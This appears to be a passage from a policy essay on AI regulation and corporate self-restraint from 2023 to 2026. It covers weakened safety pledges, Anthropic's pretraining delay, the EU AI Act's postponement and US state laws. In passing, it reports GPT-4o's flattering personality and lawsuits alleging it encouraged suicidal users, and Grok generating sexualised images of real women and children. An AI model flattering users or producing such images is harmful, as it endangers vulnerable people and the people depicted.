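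A tax on revenue, such as a 3% token tax, would raise money much sooner than a windfall clause. An AI company with \$50 billion in revenue and no profit would owe \$1.5 billion a year under the tax and nothing under the clause. The clause takes more after a true windfall. The firm in the 2060 example would need revenue of more than \$16 trillion before the tax cost it as much. Companies have more reason to oppose the tax, because it would cost them money as soon as it passed, while the clause may never apply.

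Anthropic's founders have personally promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This could transfer a great deal of money without affecting the company's investors, so it avoids the pressure that helped end OpenAI's cap. But the promise covers only the founders' own shares, and the founders choose the causes.

### Safety promises and a late delay

AI companies have also promised to hold back their technology, and several later weakened those promises. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons, but removed this pledge from its principles in February 2025. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI smarter than people. Leike, who had warned about loopholes in the windfall clause, was one of the two leaders of that research. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to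 products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received the promised computing power.

The companies cited competition as the reason for some of the changes. OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without similar ones. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders argued that stopping while others went ahead would help nobody.

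These cases do not show how often such promises fail, because journalists pay more attention to broken promises than to kept ones. Anthropic kept one in May 2025, when it released a model under the stricter protections its policy required, since it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a biological weapon. But the companies wrote these policies themselves and could change them without anyone else's consent, so the policies are weaker than a windfall clause that an outside party can enforce.

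In November 2026, when Anthropic was earning tens of billions of dollars a year, it postponed pretraining its next model, the first and usually longest stage of training, until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced the delay. The essay was a sequel to one from September in which he had called for slower AI development, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

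The delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself even after it has a lot of revenue. But Anthropic, which depended heavily on AI revenue, kept selling its existing models and delayed only a model that nobody yet depended on. It could also end the delay whenever it liked.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project call his essay a step in the right direction, but they think making the risks very small will require many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, while Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

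Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause nine months before the delay, so the promise is not a good explanation for the delay. Perhaps the company's leaders had become more worried, or hoped that rivals would follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But neither company can count on the other to slow down, and Amodei's essay sets out principles for a law that would apply to all the companies, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI.

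## AI rules made while dependence grows, 2023 to 2026

Governments wrote most of their first AI laws between 2023 and 2026, while companies, users and public bodies were coming to rely on the technology. These laws are too recent to show much about how long such rules last, but the period does show how proposals fared as dependence grew. Revenue, use and institutional reliance have grown at very different rates, so the increase in dependence varies with the measure used.

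### How much already depends on AI

Revenue has grown fastest. Anthropic took in \$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from \$1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about \$50 billion a year by the end of November, though it had hardly grown in two months. The two companies' combined revenue was almost \$120 billion a year.

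Anthropic has also made nearly \$900 billion in spending commitments, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It will probably need much higher revenue to pay for them. A rule that slowed its growth could therefore seriously harm the company even without reducing its current sales, so it has more at stake than its current revenue.

Investors are exposed as well. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up almost 49% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Of the earlier booms it compared, only nineteenth-century railways had a larger share of the market. The 49% figure overstates dependence on AI, since it includes eight utilities and counts a company's whole value even if AI brings in only part of its income. Still, anyone whose pension tracks the index now has a small stake in how governments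 treat these companies.

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, up from about 900 million users and 50 million individual subscribers in February, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Paying users roughly doubled while total users rose by a third, which suggests that dependence per user is growing too. Much of the use was shallow in June 2025, when 57% of US adults surveyed said someone in their household had recently used AI, but only 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

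Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to almost nine in ten because researchers measure different things. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the results for all businesses, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by business size. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census results with payment records from the finance company Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

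| Firms covered | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| All US businesses, early October 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 staff, October 2026 | Any use in the past two weeks | 40.7% | Willison |
| US businesses in Ramp's records, September 2026 | Paying for AI that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to an executive | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
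| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

None of these figures shows what would happen if the firms had to stop using AI. The executives who used it spent only about 1.5 hours a week on it, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 95.7% of US businesses saw no effect on their number of staff, with the information sector the main exception. Firms that AI has changed so little could presumably give it up without much trouble. But both surveys are from last winter or earlier, and Anthropic's revenue since then suggests that some customers, such as software companies, now rely heavily on AI.

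Governments' dependence is harder to measure. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the previous year's number, but most such lists mix trivial uses with vital ones. A dispute in February 2026 gave a better indication. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He gave departments like Defense, which evidently could not replace the models immediately, up to six months to stop.

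### When OpenAI withdrew a popular model

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users were attached to the warm and often flattering personality of one of the older models, GPT-4o. Some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Six months later, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. It gave two weeks' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that meant 0.1% of all weekly users, it was about 900,000 people. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. Several families had by then sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicidal users, so the company had more reason to remove the model, and doing so affected fewer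 people.

The two attempts suggest that user dependence can shrink if people have time to move to a substitute, much as dependence on leaded petrol shrank when drivers replaced their cars. The case is a mild test because everybody kept access to a chatbot. The company could also reverse its decision without legal consequences, and a legislature might find it harder to do so as quickly.

A company cannot withdraw a model in this way once it has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and copying the model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within days of the app becoming popular, but the weights were already on computers all over the world. A later law could reduce use of such a model by stopping cloud companies from hosting it, since large models need expensive hardware, but it could not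 recover every copy. A government that wants to prevent any use of a dangerous open model therefore has to act before its release, even if few people would depend on it.

### Europe's AI Act and its postponement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament's *AI Act* describes how legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Act took legal effect in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the systems.

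High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An amendment in July 2026 clarified this exemption. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the exemption depends on whether a first unit was on the market in time. A company that sells one copy of a hiring program just before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards under the exemption.

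Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 instead have a grace period until August 2027 to comply. This grace period probably matters less, because AI companies replace their leading models often, while a hospital or an employer may keep the same high-risk system for a decade. GPT-4o qualified, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT 18 months before the period ends.

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about \$2 billion.

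The AI Act's high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Eurostat found that the share of EU companies using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. The EU adopted the law early, but at that pace, the share of companies using AI would rise by almost another nine percentage points during the 16-month delay.

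In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They said the rules were unclear and would hurt Europe's competitiveness. American technology companies and the US government also criticized the Act. The European Commission at first refused to pause the rules. In September, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, whose report on Europe's economy had been influential, suggested delaying the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed this in November. More than 100 civil-society groups objected.

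The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act states its duties in general terms, so companies need standards to know details such as how accurate a system must be or which tests to run. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the delay as a way to make standards and guidelines available before the duties begin. The Commission had also missed its deadline for explaining which systems counted as high-risk.

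The timing of the rules for general-purpose models supports this explanation. They started on time, even though they bind the companies with the most AI revenue and the open letter had asked to delay them too. A code of practice for these models had been ready since July 2025. If dependence on AI revenue were the main cause of the delay, legislators should have relaxed these rules first. But most of that revenue goes to American companies, so European legislators had less reason to protect it, while the high-risk rules would have burdened banks, employers and manufacturers in their own countries.

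Unfinished standards only partly explain the amendment. They were already late in July 2025, when the Commission ruled out a pause, so political opinion had probably shifted by November. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendment also simplified duties for smaller organisations, which the lack of standards did not require. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that the amendment's supporters spoke of "simplification" and of protecting competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and complains that the amendment only bought time. If it did only buy time, the substance of the rule has survived its first serious challenge, at least until the next deadline approaches.

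The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. These give companies more certainty, but the duties can't begin sooner if the standards arrive early.

### California's failed bill and its successors

In October 2023, when OpenAI's revenue was still below \$2 billion a year, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Ideology explains the revocation better than dependence on AI does, since Trump had promised it during the campaign and called the order an obstacle to innovation.

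California's legislature then approved a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than \$100 million to train to have a safety plan, the ability to shut the model down, and a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and noted that California was home to most of the world's leading AI companies.

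A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* he had commissioned after the veto. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which its legislature then amended to bring it closer to California's law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how states have since begun to go beyond reporting. Illinois will require outside audits, and California will oversee the organisations that verify AI risks.

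| Bill | Result | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report |
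| Illinois law | Enacted in 2026 | Independent audits |

The successful laws are less strict than SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow policies of a kind that several already had, and its largest fine is \$1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. Growing dependence could explain the weaker law, since OpenAI's revenue more than tripled between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, but Illinois brought back audits in 2026, when revenue was far higher still. Over the whole period, dependence grew, laws became more likely to pass, and their strictness fell and then partly recovered.

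The state laws also cast doubt on whether AI ever had the early stage Wansley described, when firms are weak and have no lobby. A technology that develops inside an established industry can have political protection before it earns revenue. OpenAI was young in 2024, but Google and Meta had employed lobbyists for years, as had the investors who fought SB 1047.

### The fight over state laws

AI companies next sought to stop states from making such rules. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters of the ban said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. In July, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after Republican governors and child-safety groups objected. An attempt to attach a similar ban to a defence bill failed that autumn.

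These defeats fit the lobbying study by Baumgartner and his colleagues, who found that defenders of the existing policy usually win. Industry is normally the defender, but here the states already had the power to legislate, so the AI industry had to persuade Congress to take it away. Chemical manufacturers got a national law in 2016 partly by accepting stronger federal rules, but the 2025 proposals offered no federal safety rules in return.

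Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the question of whether to override them returned to Congress. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found both parties still divided in September 2026. Some Republicans wanted to override the state laws, while others joined many Democrats in defending them.

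The industry has also spent heavily on lobbying and elections. OpenAI increased its federal lobbying spending from \$260,000 in 2023 to almost \$1.8 million in 2024. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than \$100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta funded its own groups, while Anthropic gave \$20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

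Firms organised as their stakes grew, as theories of concentrated interests predict. The effect on laws is less clear. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, a summary of a CNBC report, mentions a "dramatic backlash" against AI in the midterm elections of November 2026. Industry money did not prevent that backlash. The companies also did not all share the same interest, and a group on the other side can recruit a company like Anthropic.

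### Congress and the companies that asked for rules

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, called for more regulation, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The government declined to act. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested a body modelled on FINRA, which is funded by American stockbrokers and supervises them under a government agency. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies could slow down if they wished but that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately.

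Large AI companies have not all opposed regulation, though their requests for it may mean less than they seem to. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, reports that most major developers would accept a powerful regulator as long as it bound their rivals too. Leading companies can also benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in private that a national regulator was a flawed idea, and one determined opponent with access to the president may have more influence than several lukewarm supporters.

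Opponents of AI rules most often cite rivalry with China. This argument probably has some force of its own, since it persuades people who have no stake in an AI company. But it can't explain the rejection of rules that would hardly slow anyone down, and security concerns sometimes favour restriction. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks, Ramzanali and Lenhart report. The episode shows that officials can use existing powers to restrict a profitable product very quickly, but that such a restriction may not last long when no statute supports it.

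Congress might have done nothing even without these pressures. It was about to leave for the election campaign, and NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber. Asked about AI, Senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not passed a budget either. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Because this Congress passes so little, a stalled bill is weak evidence that society has come to depend on what the bill would restrict.

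### Late restrictions that passed quickly

The amendment that delayed Europe's high-risk rules also banned AI systems made to "undress" people in photographs. In the last days of 2025 and the first weeks of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of a huge number of real women and some children. The Commission's proposal for the amendment had not mentioned such images, but legislators added the ban after the scandal. The ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal.

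The EU imposed this ban quickly even though image generators were already in wide use by 2026. Society depended on the technology, but not on using it to undress people in images. Few companies earned much from that use, and hardly anyone would defend it in public. A developer can block such requests and go on selling its image generator. The distinction between a technology and one of its uses also helps explain why the US Congress, which has passed so few AI rules, adopted the Take It Down Act in 2025, by 409 votes to 2 in the House. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

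Schools fit less well with the claim that early limits are easier. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its school network in December 2022, within two weeks of its release, and New York City did so the next month. Almost no pupils or teachers depended on it then. New York dropped its ban in May 2023, and its schools chancellor admitted that the city had acted out of fear and overlooked the technology's potential. Students then took up AI in huge numbers. In September 2026, Education Week reported that both cities were restricting it again. New York had banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

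The early limit lasted four months, and the districts returned to the idea after use had spread, as happened with New York's cap on Uber. By then, teachers and parents had seen what students did with the technology, so visible harm had risen along with use. Schools could also go back to books and paper. The new rules leave AI companies free to sell to adults, and students can still use AI at home. These gaps must make the rules easier to adopt but less effective. It is too soon to know whether they will last longer than the early limit.

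Voters would apparently welcome more restrictions on AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Most US households already use AI, so use has not made people content to leave it unrestricted. This matches Smiley and Fisher's finding that people tend to distrust technologies invented during their lifetime.

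But the polls did not measure how many people would accept a worse chatbot or a lower pension. They are better evidence against the idea that Congress has not acted because voters are attached to AI. They suggest that the obstacle is mainly politicians, parties and some companies.

### The case for waiting

Some people think regulators should hold back even if an early rule would be easy to pass. Chisholm makes this case in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. New technologies such as printing, cars and aeroplanes caused alarm that later faded, and the real dangers were often ones few people had foreseen. Regulators also have lopsided incentives. If they approve a drug that kills someone, there are hearings and headlines, but if they approve a good drug late, nobody can identify the patients who died because of the delay. Chisholm's example of a harmful early rule is the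 American requirement that operators keep drones within sight, which has held back deliveries of medicine.

The internet is the usual precedent in debates over when to regulate AI, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes how both sides cite it. Advocates of restraint credit the light rules of the 1990s with creating online commerce, while advocates of precaution blame the same rules for social media's effects on mental health and democracy. Both may be right, since a policy can produce large benefits and large harms. Judging whether the early restraint was worth it therefore requires some way of weighing the benefits against the harms.

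Chisholm's main argument is that AI is already regulated, because laws on fraud, negligence, discrimination and price-fixing apply whatever tool the offender uses. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A legislature that acts early has to guess at problems that judges can learn about from real disputes. Wimbish and Dayen, who write from the political left and agree with Chisholm about little else, also ask why Congress would panic when it could use existing laws.

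It works best for harms that are frequent, moderate and easy to trace. Suppose instead that a company worth \$100 billion has a 1% chance of causing \$1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is \$10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so it expects to lose only

$$0.01 \times \$100 \text{ billion} = \$1 \text{ billion}.$$

A company that considers only its own losses would spend at most a tenth of what the risk warrants on prevention. Liability also applies only after the harm, too late to protect the victims of a catastrophe, and a court can't recall published model weights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with such risks. Chisholm would accept a rule made before anyone is hurt if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short, and tailor the remedy to it.

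Ramzanali and Lenhart think that relying on old laws creates problems that grow over time. They compare it to the "technical debt" that programmers take on when they patch software instead of rebuilding it, which makes every later change harder. Congress never wrote suitable rules for search engines, app stores or the trade in personal data, and AI companies now build on all of these. On this view, waiting leaves legislators with more to regulate and stronger companies resisting them. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency now, with powers over safety testing, competition and data. They think laws aimed at a few leading AI developers may be necessary but are far from enough.
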